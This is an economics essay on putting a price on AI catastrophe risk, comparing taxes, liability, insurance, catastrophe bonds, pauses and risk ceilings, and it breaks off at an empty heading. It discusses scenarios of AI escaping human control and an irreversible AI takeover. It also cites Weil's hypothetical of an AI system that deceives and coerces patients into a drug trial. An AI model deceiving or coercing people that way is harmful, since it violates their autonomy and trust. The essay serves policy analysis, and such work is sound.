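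Aviation fuel resembles the last row of the first table, where the final tonnes cost more to remove than the regulator expected. Many small planes can fly on lower-octane unleaded fuel, but high-performance planes, which burn most of the leaded fuel, need more octane, and engine failure in flight can kill people. A tax on the lead would give pilots of the smaller planes a reason to switch wherever airports sell an alternative. A ban that took effect before a suitable replacement was widely available would ground many of the high-performance planes.

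## How large a price on AI catastrophe would be

Unlike the harm from leaded gasoline, an AI catastrophe has never happened, so a price on one would have to combine an estimated probability with an estimated loss.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones describes two dangers. People could use advanced AI to design a virus worse than smallpox, or an AI system could be so much more capable than people that they can't control it. Either could cause human extinction, and in the second case people could also survive but permanently lose control. A Pigouvian price would fall on actions that make these outcomes more likely, such as training or releasing a new AI model. As with a carbon price, the charge would be the added probability of each outcome multiplied by the loss it would cause.

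US agencies value a statistical life at about 10 million dollars. At that value, the deaths of all 340 million US residents would be a loss of 3,400 trillion dollars. An action that adds one percentage point to the probability of extinction would therefore cost 34 trillion dollars, which is more than the United States produces in a year. A bill of 10 billion dollars corresponds to an added probability of about 3 in a million.

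These figures count only American deaths. If each of the other 7.9 billion people counted at a tenth of the American value, the loss would more than triple. A loss of control that left people alive would need a separate value.

### A ban at one probability and a charge at another

Suppose a developer expects to earn 20 billion dollars from a new model, after paying all its other costs.

| Added probability of extinction | Tax | Developer's choice |
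|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $34 trillion | Abandon the model |
| 1 in 10,000 | $340 billion | Abandon the model |
| 1 in 100,000 | $34 billion | Abandon the model |
| 1 in a million | $3.4 billion | Release it and pay |
| 1 in 100 million | $34 million | Release it and pay |

The developer breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is about 6 in a million. Above that, the tax works as a ban, and the regulator doesn't need to know whether the true probability is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. At 1 in 100 million, the tax is a minor business expense. But between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, a tenfold error in the estimate determines whether anyone can use the model.

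The table assumes that the developer would have to pay whatever it owed, although no company owns anything close to 34 trillion dollars.

### Why spending on safety is not a tax rate

Jones's best-known figures are estimates of how much society should spend on making advanced AI safer, assuming that companies will develop it. They don't measure how large a price on AI catastrophe would be.

Jones's short calculation also values a life at 10 million dollars. At that value, a person would pay 100,000 dollars to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, which is more than a year of American output per person (about 85,000 dollars). If the danger lies in the next two decades, the payment spread over that period is roughly 5 percent of output a year. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of output in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent.

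Whether the money is worth spending depends on what it achieves, so Jones also built a model. In the baseline, there is a 1 percent chance that everyone dies at the end of ten years. No amount of money can remove half of that risk. The other half shrinks by 50 percent for each full year's output that society spends on safety. If s is the share of output spent every year for ten years, then

remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)^(10s)

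The best s is 15.8 percent, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption.

| Assumption | Best spending, as a share of yearly output |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
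| A year's output removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with random assumptions, including an initial risk between zero and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of output. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs, and zero in 33 percent. One percent of American output is more than 310 billion dollars a year (Gilson 2026).

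The right tax depends on how much risk an action adds, so none of these percentages, which depend on how much risk a dollar of spending can remove, is a tax rate. In some of the runs with zero spending, the risk is serious but money does little to reduce it, so spending on safety would be a waste. A developer who added a percentage point to the risk in such a world would still do $34 trillion of expected harm. The last two rows of the table also show the difference, since spending is lower than in the baseline both when safety work is less effective and when it is so effective that society needs less of it.

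Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research. A tax that raised 310 billion dollars a year could pay for the 1 percent. But Plott's objection to taxing a factory's product instead of its smoke applies here, because the tax would be the same on a chip used to forecast the weather as on one used to train a dangerous model.

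### The case from present lives alone

Jones's baseline gives no weight to future generations. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley reach a similar conclusion about spending with the ordinary methods of American agencies. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, propose a ten-year programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than 400 billion dollars and to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value that cut as follows:

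1. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9. The programme therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At 7 million dollars a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth 1.27 trillion dollars.
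4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, discounting at 7 percent a year reduces it to 646 billion.

About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. The benefit from those years alone is 517 billion dollars, still more than the cost.

The weak point is the assumed cut of 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley don't derive from a model. They ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit the available evidence, and they consider it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. The programme would still pass their test if the cut were only 0.062 points. But at most 10 billion dollars of the budget is for AI, and most of the rest is for detecting and preventing pandemics. The calculation is therefore better evidence for the programme as a whole than for any figure about AI.

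A tax based on the cautious official assumptions would be about 6.5 trillion dollars per extra percentage point of risk, instead of 34 trillion. Both sets of assumptions are defensible, and the taxes they imply differ by a factor of about five, which is small compared with the disagreement about probabilities.

### How far apart the probability estimates are

In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh calls a survey published in 2025 by Katja Grace and colleagues the most informative recent evidence on expert beliefs. The survey covers 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. It asked about the chance that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded, and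 between 41 and 51 percent of the researchers gave a probability above 10 percent. Leigh also cites individual estimates collected by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, which range from zero to 20 percent or more.

The researchers answered in 2023, before many of the systems now in use existed. Such answers may also be unreliable. Shulman and Thornley point out that in an earlier survey of the same kind, small changes in wording changed the answers by an implausibly large amount.

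Even a perfect survey of this kind would not give a tax rate, because respondents estimate the total risk from AI, while the tax depends on the risk that one action adds. If the next 1,000 major models contributed equally to the total risk, each would add a thousandth of it.

| Total risk | Tax on each model |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | $3.4 billion |
| 5% | $170 billion |
| 20% | $680 billion |

The developer in the earlier example would pay the first bill but abandon its model if charged either of the others. The equal shares are also arbitrary. If nearly all the danger comes from a few of the most capable models, the tax on the rest should be close to zero.

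The price depends on the average probability, not the median. Jones reports that the average answers in the Grace survey were above 10 percent. In the main case, his own simulations limit the initial risk to 2 percent. When he raised that limit to 10 percent, the best level of spending to reduce the risk averaged 20.7 percent of output.

### Can the value of a life stretch this far?

The figure of 10 million dollars a life comes from what people would pay to avoid small risks, often about 1,000 dollars for a risk of around 1 in 10,000. Multiplying that payment by 100 gives the 100,000 dollars for a 1 percent risk, but few people could pay that out of a year's income, and each further sacrifice would hurt more than the one before. A simplified version of Jones's baseline assumes that sacrifices don't become more painful, which is partly why its best level of spending is 40 percent of output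 instead of 15.8 percent.

The multiplication could also understate the loss from a large risk. Very few people would accept certain death for 10 million dollars. If the right measure is the compensation people would demand for a risk that someone else imposes on them, the loss could be far higher.

Neither problem matters much at the probabilities where a tax would differ from a ban. A 10-billion-dollar bill for an added risk of 3 in a million is about 30 dollars per resident, well within the range agencies normally deal with. At an added risk of 1 percent, the estimate of 34 trillion dollars is unreliable, but a tax of even a thousandth of that would stop the developer in the example.

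Another problem, which applies even to small risks, is that the method treats a 3-in-a-million chance that all Americans die together as equal to about 1,000 separate deaths. Jones makes the same assumption in *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal version 2024). He acknowledges that many people would consider a chance of extinction worse than the same expected number of individual deaths, and that this would call for more caution.

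One reason to consider extinction worse is that it would also prevent future generations from existing. In one version of his 2025 model, Jones adds a single future generation as large as the present population and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of an average American today, because that American is already about 40. This triples the loss and raises the best level of spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of output. In the tax example, one percentage point of risk would cost 102 trillion dollars, and the developer would break even at a risk of 2 in a million. With 100 such generations, the break-even risk would be about 3 in 100 million.

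There is no obvious place to stop adding generations. Discounting would limit the total, but Leigh notes that at 5 percent a year, one life today would count for more than 8 billion lives 500 years from now. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any increase in its probability has an infinite price, as in Weitzman's theorem.

Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government shouldn't rely on this reasoning, because it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. They would instead count what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people. At 5 dollars per citizen per year, that would provide 1.65 billion dollars a year for projects such as shelters from which survivors could rebuild. This method gives a usable number, but future people have no say in it.

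### The benefits people would give up

A tax that stops a dangerous model also stops whatever good it would have done. *The A.I. Dilemma* asks how much risk of extinction those benefits could justify. In its simplest version, AI raises consumption by 10 percent for every year that people use it, but each year also brings a risk of extinction. People should continue as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

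Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about six times a year's consumption. A yearly risk of 1 percent makes the left side 6 percent, so continuing is worthwhile, but a risk of 2 percent makes it 12 percent, so people should stop at once. Jones says he made up both risks to illustrate how sensitive the answer is to the level of risk.

When the risk is 1 percent, the best stopping point depends on η, the risk aversion in Weitzman's utility function. The value of a year of life rises as people get richer, and people should stop when that value reaches ten times consumption. At η = 1 that takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times as rich and have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. At η = 2 it takes only four and a half years, and the total risk of extinction is 4 percent.

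A second version has a single risk at the start. The table shows the largest risk worth taking if AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, if it also halves the death rate, or if it immediately makes consumption infinite without lowering the death rate.

| Aversion to risk | Faster growth | Faster growth and half as many deaths | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| η just above 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
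| η = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| η = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

At η = 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a modest risk, because extra consumption is worth less and less to people who already have plenty, but longer lives don't lose value in this way. Halving a yearly death rate of 1 percent would save 1.7 million Americans a year, worth $17 trillion at $10 million per life. Two years of these savings would offset the $34 trillion cost of one more percentage point of extinction risk, if every life counts the same.

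These benefits are very large and hypothetical, and Jones leaves out the option of waiting until safety research has lowered the risk. But they show that a tax only on harm ignores benefits the developer can't collect. Suppose the 20-billion-dollar model would also bring its users 100 billion dollars of these benefits. Society gains from the model as long as the added risk is below about 35 in a million. With the tax, though, the developer will abandon it at any risk above 6 in a million. Pigou's method would combine the tax with a bounty for the uncollected benefits, which the government would also have to estimate.

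### Several catastrophes at once

The price of AI risk also depends on what else could go wrong. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show this with two catastrophes that are both certain to happen in the future unless people prevent them. Each would cut consumption in half. People could prevent either one by giving up a share of their consumption, now and in the future. With η = 2, the most they would give up is:

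- 33 percent to prevent one catastrophe if it is the only one;
- 40 percent to prevent one if the other will still happen;
- 60 percent to prevent both.

The second figure is higher than the first because people facing another catastrophe will be poorer, so each dollar of future consumption matters more to them. But the value of preventing both is 60 percent rather than 80, because people who have already given up 40 percent can't easily spare as much again.

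Suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 35 percent. Preventing either one passes a cost-benefit test on its own, since 35 is less than 40. But once people have prevented one, preventing the other is worth only 33 percent of what they have left, so the best policy is to prevent just one. With three catastrophes, Martin and Pindyck find a case in which people should prevent the second and third but not the first, even though the first would be the best choice if they could prevent only one.

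A government therefore can't add Jones's 15.8 percent for AI to similar figures for pandemics and nuclear war. Martin and Pindyck say the usual test works for projects that are small compared with the economy, provided there aren't too many of them. Shulman and Thornley's programme largely avoids the problem because 400 billion dollars over ten years is only about 0.13 percent of American output, and a 10-billion-dollar tax bill is smaller still.

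Jones notes that his model could include other extinction risks as a higher discount rate. This would slightly lower the value of safer AI, just as the risk of an asteroid strike lowers the carbon tax.

### Are the numbers too soft to tax?

Insurers can price fire cover because they know how often houses catch fire, which Leigh puts at about one in 300 each year. There is no such record for AI catastrophe. Economists call this lack of known odds Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk with known odds.

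Averaging the experts' estimates doesn't solve the problem because, as with a carbon price, the highest estimate largely determines the result. If three experts put the added risk from a model at 1 in 10 million, 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, the tax is about 115 billion dollars. Without the third expert, it is 1.9 billion. A developer would have good reason to fight over who sits on the panel. No later evidence would settle the matter, since all three experts expect years without a catastrophe.

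Leigh accepts that the probabilities are uncertain but argues that without cost-benefit analysis, governments would have no disciplined way to consider the size of the loss. The alternatives to a tax also imply numbers. For example, a government that values each life at 10 million dollars might face the model described earlier, which is worth 120 billion dollars to its developer and users together.

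- If it allows the release without conditions, it is acting as if the added risk is below 35 in a million.
- If it bans the release, it is acting as if the risk is higher than that.
- If it requires a billion dollars of safety testing, it is acting as if the tests will reduce the risk by at least 3 in 10 million.

A limit on the risk per month needs an estimate as well, to determine whether a developer is within it.

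This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a ban or a free market avoids guesswork, but it doesn't show that a tax is equally practical. The government can permit or ban this model by deciding only whether the risk is above or below 35 in a million, whereas to tax it, the government has to publish an estimate of the risk and defend the resulting tax. If every credible estimate is above 1 in 1,000, that difference hardly matters, because any tax based on them would stop the model. When the estimates run from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000, both methods can fail, but a tax has one advantage. If regulators can tell that one model is ten times as dangerous as another, its tax will be ten times as high, which gives developers a reason to build the safer one.

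## Whether AI developers would respond correctly to such a price

Suppose a developer would earn 50 billion dollars by releasing a new AI system that might cause a catastrophe costing other people 10 trillion dollars. Society puts the chance at 1 percent, so the expected harm is 100 billion dollars and the release isn't worth it. The developer puts the chance at 0.1 percent. If the government charges for the harm only after a catastrophe, the developer expects to pay 10 billion dollars, so it releases the system.

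The developer may also be judgment-proof, meaning that it couldn't pay the full damages it owed. If it can pay at most $1 trillion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having to pay that amount, its expected bill is only $1 billion. The table shows the expected bill in each case.

| Developer's estimate of the chance | It can pay the full $10 trillion | It can pay at most $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
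| 1%, like society | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| 0.1% | $10 billion | $1 billion |

The bill deters only a developer that shares society's estimate and can pay in full. A $100 billion charge collected before release would stop the developer in all four cases.

### Developers who are more optimistic than the regulator

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a developer whose beliefs about the risks are private and more optimistic than society's. Their model has two periods, which stand for the short run and the long run:

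1. In the first period, the developer releases an algorithm to everyone or tests it on a limited number of users.
2. Each user adds to a harm that falls on the whole population. Nobody knows how large the harm is.
3. A larger test has a better chance of producing information about the harm, which everyone can see.
4. In the second period, the developer either releases the algorithm to everyone or withdraws it. Withdrawal ends the harm.

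The developer suffers from the harm as much as any one household does, but ignores the harm to other households. If it agrees with society about the risks, a tax equal to the realised harm leads it to choose the best test and the best release. If it is more optimistic than society, it expects a smaller tax bill and releases algorithms that society would hold back. A developer that is certain its algorithm is harmless will ignore the tax, whatever the rate.

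A tax charged in advance, based on the regulator's estimate of the harm, works better in the second period. The regulator can set it at zero if the algorithm is worth releasing. If it isn't, the regulator can tax away the whole sale price, so that no developer gains from releasing it.

In the first period, even a tax charged in advance can lead to too much testing. An optimistic developer expects good news from a test, so it values the test more than society does. Suppose society sees a 20 percent chance that a test will show the algorithm to be worth releasing, while the developer sees a 40 percent chance. If the chance of learning something grows with the square root of the number of testers, the developer will want a test four times as large as is best for society, for example 40,000 people instead of 10,000.

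The regulator could add a surcharge for optimistic developers, but they would then claim to be pessimists. Because the regulator can't tell the two apart, it can only choose a tax rate that suits developers on average.

### Approval in two stages

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that the regulator control quantities. It first decides whether to approve a full release or require a test with a maximum number of testers. After the test, it either approves the algorithm for everyone or orders the developer to withdraw it.

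In the model, this rule reaches the optimum, and the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. Every developer would like a larger test than the regulator allows, so they all use exactly the permitted number of testers. The rule also works if developers can't pay more than their sales revenue. Under that limit, a tax in advance leads to oversized tests even when everyone agrees about the risks, because the tax on each tester can't exceed the price the tester pays.

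A tax could copy the approval rule by taking all of a developer's gains whenever the developer departs from the permitted number of users. Like Kaplow and Shavell's infinite tax above a limit, such a tax is effectively a quantity limit.

The model's most important assumption for a catastrophe is that a release can be reversed. Harm in the model is also proportional to the number of users, so a small test does little damage. Neither assumption fits a system that could cause a catastrophe from a single copy. If the full 1 percent risk in the opening example applied to a test on 1,000 people, the test would cause 100 billion dollars of expected harm to find out whether a 50-billion-dollar release was safe. The regulator would need a safer way to learn this, such as having experts probe the system in isolation, which works only if the system stays isolated.

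Guerreiro and colleagues quote a 2025 interview in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the risks are real but that the only way to address them is "to ship product and learn". This approach is reasonable when people can recover from a mistake and withdraw the product.

The model's optimum also depends on society's beliefs, which the regulator shares. If the developer in the opening example is right about the 0.1 percent, the expected harm is only 10 billion dollars, and blocking the release wastes 40 billion. A tax on realised harm would have led to the right decision. The case for approval in advance is therefore strongest when developers have a reason to fool themselves, or when a mistake would be too large for them to pay for.

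### When the first system adds most of the risk

A single price per system also requires the harms from different systems to be additive, and AI risks may not be. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each developer chooses how tightly to restrict a new technology. A catastrophe happens if the least restricted version crosses an unknown threshold, so a second version with the same restrictions adds no risk.

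Suppose ten developers could each release a system at the same new level of capability, and each would earn 50 billion dollars. There is a 1 percent chance that systems at this level are dangerous, in which case the first one released causes the 10-trillion-dollar catastrophe. The expected harm is 100 billion dollars whether one developer releases or all ten do. Releasing all ten systems is worth the risk because together they would earn 500 billion dollars, but releasing only one is not.

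Marginal damage is 100 billion dollars for the first system and zero for the rest. No developer will pay 100 billion to go first, so a tax equal to marginal damage keeps all ten out, and society loses a net gain of 400 billion. An average charge of 10 billion each would bring in all ten, but it would also admit a lone developer whose system's expected harm was twice its earnings. The regulator therefore has to compare total benefits with total harm, as with the dead river.

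The example is extreme. Later systems would probably add some risk, because they differ from the first and give criminals more opportunities for misuse. But if the first release shows whether a capability level is safe, its price should still be much higher than the tenth's.

### Racing against a rival

Developers in Polborn's model also compete, and a less restricted system is more likely to win. A developer that is more careful than its least careful rival lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all developers therefore choose the same restrictions, and the one most eager to win determines how loose those can be. If a small lead raises the chance of winning enough, they all drop their restrictions, even if they value winning far less than they fear the catastrophe.

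A race also makes it hard to say how much risk one firm adds. Suppose winning is worth $100 billion to each of two firms, and a catastrophe would cost each of them $1 trillion. Whichever firm wins, its system has a 20 percent chance of causing the catastrophe.

| Outcome | Expected value to a firm |
|---|---|
| Neither firm builds the system | $0 |
| The firm wins | −$120 billion |
| Its rival wins | −$200 billion |

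Both firms would prefer that nobody build the system, but each would rather win than lose, so each will race if it expects the other to. As long as one firm is building, the second adds nothing to the risk, because the winner's system is equally dangerous either way. When both are building, a regulator who charges each firm for the risk it adds, given what its rival is doing, will therefore charge nothing. If neither firm were building, the first to start would add the full 20 percent and owe a prohibitive tax. A tax based on correctly measured marginal damage is thus consistent with both firms racing untaxed and with both staying out.

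A tax of more than 80 billion dollars on the winner would end this race, because winning would then be worse than losing. If one of the two firms is in a country without the tax, the other drops out, and the untaxed firm's best choice is then to stop too. But if it keeps building, perhaps because it doubts that its rival has stopped, the risk stays at 20 percent.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms makes the race faster and raises the chance that AGI, once it arrives, is disastrous.

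They find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value, as in the two-firm example. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

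The effect of a tax on resources also depends on the critical size. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They raise the risk of disaster when the number of firms is above the critical size, but below it they can make AGI safer because developers have more to spend on safety. With few firms, a tax on AI chips, which Jones suggested considering, could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it came, unless the government spent the revenue on safety. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

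In Polborn's earlier model, by contrast, recklessness is greatest with two rivals and falls as more join, because a small lead is then less likely to decide the winner. If the most eager firm values winning at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe, the pressure to loosen restrictions is about 2.7 times as strong with two firms as with ten under his formula. One likely reason for the difference is that restrictions use up no resources in the earlier model, while in the later one money spent on safety can't be spent on speed. Both models imply that two firms are more dangerous than one, but they disagree about the effect of adding a third. Without evidence to settle this, a regulator can't know whether to tax new competitors or encourage them.

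### Charging before the catastrophe

Stricter liability does little to solve either problem in the opening example. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes a model law for American states that would make developers of the most powerful models liable, without proof of negligence, for harms such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. A large company could pay for a $1 billion accident. But for a $10 trillion catastrophe, the law would produce the bills in the first table, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue.

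An Illinois bill that OpenAI backed in April 2026 would instead limit developers' liability for harms on a similar scale if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a fee that developers would pay for each large training run. The government would estimate the cost of various disasters and survey experts, including the developers themselves, about their probabilities. Respondents would earn more for answers that proved more common than the group had predicted, a method meant to reward honesty. To remove developers' incentive to understate the risk, the government could ignore each developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee.

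This may bring out private beliefs, but it rewards honesty rather than accuracy, and a group of experts can be honestly wrong. Trout also recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training. If the fee depended on nothing else, a developer could lower it by training a smaller model but not by making a model of the same size safer. Trout criticizes American nuclear fees for a similar fault, since they depended on a plant's maximum power. Developers may also move abroad, which *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) discusses as one of the limits on AI taxes.

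Trout describes the fee as payment for government insurance, but acknowledges that governments couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe either. The fee can still put a price on extinction because the government collects it before any catastrophe happens. A developer that can't afford the fee can't train the model, so limited wealth no longer weakens the incentive to reduce the risk.

### Punitive damages for smaller harms

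The law professor Gabriel Weil would use lawsuits over smaller harms to charge for risks that are too large to insure. In Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a developer pays punitive damages, on top of ordinary compensation, when its system causes a harm that reveals such a risk. His example in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* is an AI system that deceives and coerces patients into joining a drug trial. If releasing it also created a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the developer should expect to pay a millionth of the value of extinction, spread across all the cases of this kind. Each plaintiff would receive

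punitive damages = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

Here N is the expected harm that courts could never compensate, C_P is the plaintiff's loss, and C_T is the total expected harm that courts can compensate. E_P measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury also reduce the uninsurable risk, and E_A is the average of that measure across all compensable harms.

Suppose society thinks the system in the opening example has a 10 percent chance of causing one such smaller harm. The award then has to be one trillion dollars to make the expected payment 100 billion, and the developer can barely afford that. If the developer is as optimistic about small failures as about large ones, it will put the chance at 1 percent, expect to pay 10 billion, and release the system. The award gets around the developer's limited wealth but doesn't correct its optimism. If the chance of a smaller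 harm were only 5 percent, the award would have to be two trillion dollars, which the developer couldn't pay.

Weil acknowledges in *The limits of liability* (2024) that the method fails if a catastrophe is unlikely to give any warning. Punitive damages can therefore price extinction only to the extent that smaller incidents warn of it and leave survivors who can sue. He adds that courts couldn't hold a developer responsible for publishing research that made its rivals race faster. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he accepts that developers might eliminate the small failures without doing much about the large risk, so he wants awards to depend heavily on E_P. But juries would have to estimate E_P and N, and Trout expects their estimates to vary so much that companies might prefer to invest in lawyers.

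### Catastrophe bonds

Ordinary insurance is unlikely to fill the gap. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that insurers covering cyberattacks had little data and no good way to measure a client's security. They mostly based premiums on revenue or industry, which gave clients little reason to improve their security. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests copying American nuclear insurance, in which private insurers cover about $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. The two private layers would cover just over 0.1% of a $10 trillion loss.

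In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Reti and Weil propose catastrophe bonds, which already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a fund, and the developer pays them interest. If a specified AI disaster happens, the fund pays for some of the damage and the investors lose their money. Developers with worse independent safety ratings would pay a higher rate. Because investors also set their own terms, a developer couldn't lower the rate simply by being optimistic.

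Reti and Weil suggest an interest rate of 10 to 14 percent a year, assuming investors expect to lose 2 percent a year. Five developers paying about 10 million dollars each would support a fund of 350 to 500 million. Even if a poor safety rating doubled a developer's payment, the extra 10 million would be trivial compared with the 50 billion it could earn in the opening example. Reti and Weil think the market could grow about tenfold within years, but the payments would still be far too small.

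They also expect the bonds to make extinction less likely by encouraging better safety standards. That could happen if the same precautions prevent both small and large disasters, but the interest rate can't include a charge for extinction itself. Investors can't lose more than they put in, whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $10 trillion. They also have no reason to demand extra interest for the risk that everyone dies, since holding cash instead would leave them no better off.

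## Risk ceilings, pauses and bans for AI

Extinction would leave nobody to collect damages or insurance, so some researchers want governments to limit dangerous AI development directly. They have proposed four kinds of limit.

| Limit | What the law fixes | What stays uncertain | What inspectors must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ceiling | The assessed chance of catastrophe per month | How long development takes | The risk itself |
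| Limit on inputs | How companies use their computing power | How dangerous the resulting models are | What the chips are doing |
| Temporary pause | How capable models are, for a set time | The risk once development resumes | That nobody is training a stronger model |
| Ban on a class of systems | How capable models are, until the law changes | What benefits people give up | Whether a system belongs to the class |

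All of these except the ban appear in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. It describes four options, from the simplest to the most demanding:

1. A temporary pause. Companies could use their computing power only to serve customers with existing models.
2. Minimum allocations. Companies would use at least 70 percent of their computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for building stronger models. They would have to publish the safety work, so a company that used this share to make its models more capable would also be helping its competitors.
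3. A lag. Companies could use AI to help with AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. A risk ceiling. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk, and the government would cap it, for example at 1 percent existential risk per company per month.

The group thinks a risk ceiling would be best if governments could run it well, because it rewards companies for making development safer, not just slower.

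### Where the 1 percent comes from

The 1 percent is an illustration based on several judgments. The AI Futures Project imagines a transition from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, the transition would take 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With the ceiling, the United States could lower the risk to about 40 percent and still stay ahead of China. Dividing that 40 percent among three companies gives an average of roughly 1 percent per company per month. The group would set the legal maximum above this average because the last months are the most dangerous.

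The arithmetic holds only if the safer path takes about as long as developing at full speed. If three companies each run a 1 percent risk every month, their combined risk reaches 42 percent after 18 months and 60 percent after 30. To keep it at 40 percent over 30 months, each company would have to average about 0.57 percent a month.

The AI Futures Project calls the threshold of 1 percent a month "enormously high". American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, and a risk of 1 percent a month is about 14,000 times that per hour.

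It also has doubts about the assessors. Companies will press them to find low risks, and nobody can prove that a judgment was biased, so a hostile government could use the system to punish a company it disliked. The system would also need competent assessors. The group notes that METR, which already evaluates AI companies' models, gives no numerical estimate of risk in its report.

### Two sources of danger

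The economist Li Gan turned these judgments into a model. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a working paper from November, separates the danger of operating a model from the danger of advancing to a stronger one:

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e⁻ˢ

State hazard is the monthly risk from using a model of a given capability. Step hazard is the risk that comes with each unit of progress because nobody yet knows how a stronger model will behave. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and every 0.69 added to it halves both hazards. Knowledge gained on early models also lowers the risk from later ones.

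In the full-speed scenario, a company puts half its computing power into making models more capable and 5 percent into safety research. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

The hardest number to estimate is how much a month of safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. Gan chose a value that would make a 12-month pause lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent, treating the AI Futures Project's ceiling as if it were such a pause. At that value, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

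Gan's ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for all three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. It is higher than 1 percent partly because it is a maximum, not an average. He also chose it so that, at the fitted productivity, a company that slows down just enough to obey it finishes exactly a year late. A year is roughly how long the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up if American development stopped.

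### Uncertain delay or uncertain risk

Each rule fixes one outcome and leaves another uncertain, as prices and quantities do. The table compares Gan's ceiling with minimum allocations that leave 7.7 percent of computing power for building stronger models. The full-speed risk is 75 percent in every row.

| Productivity of safety research | Delay under the ceiling | Risk under the ceiling | Delay under the allocations | Risk under the allocations |
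|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 12 months | 65% | 12 months | 16% |
| Half as high | 25 months | 82% | 12 months | 40% |
| A quarter as high | 52 months | 95% | 12 months | 60% |

If safety research is weak, the ceiling makes catastrophe more likely than full-speed development does, because people live with a slightly lower monthly hazard for much longer. A hazard of 0.0492 every month for 30 months would mean a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. A monthly ceiling therefore also needs a limit on total risk, which Gan mentions as an alternative.

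The allocations do better here partly because they shift computing power to safety research from the start. Under the ceiling, the simulated company makes no changes until it reaches the limit, and Gan says this is not the best way to comply. But if safety research achieved nothing, the allocations would raise the risk from 75 to about 80 percent by keeping each dangerous model in use for longer.

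### How Gan gets from 75 to 8 percent

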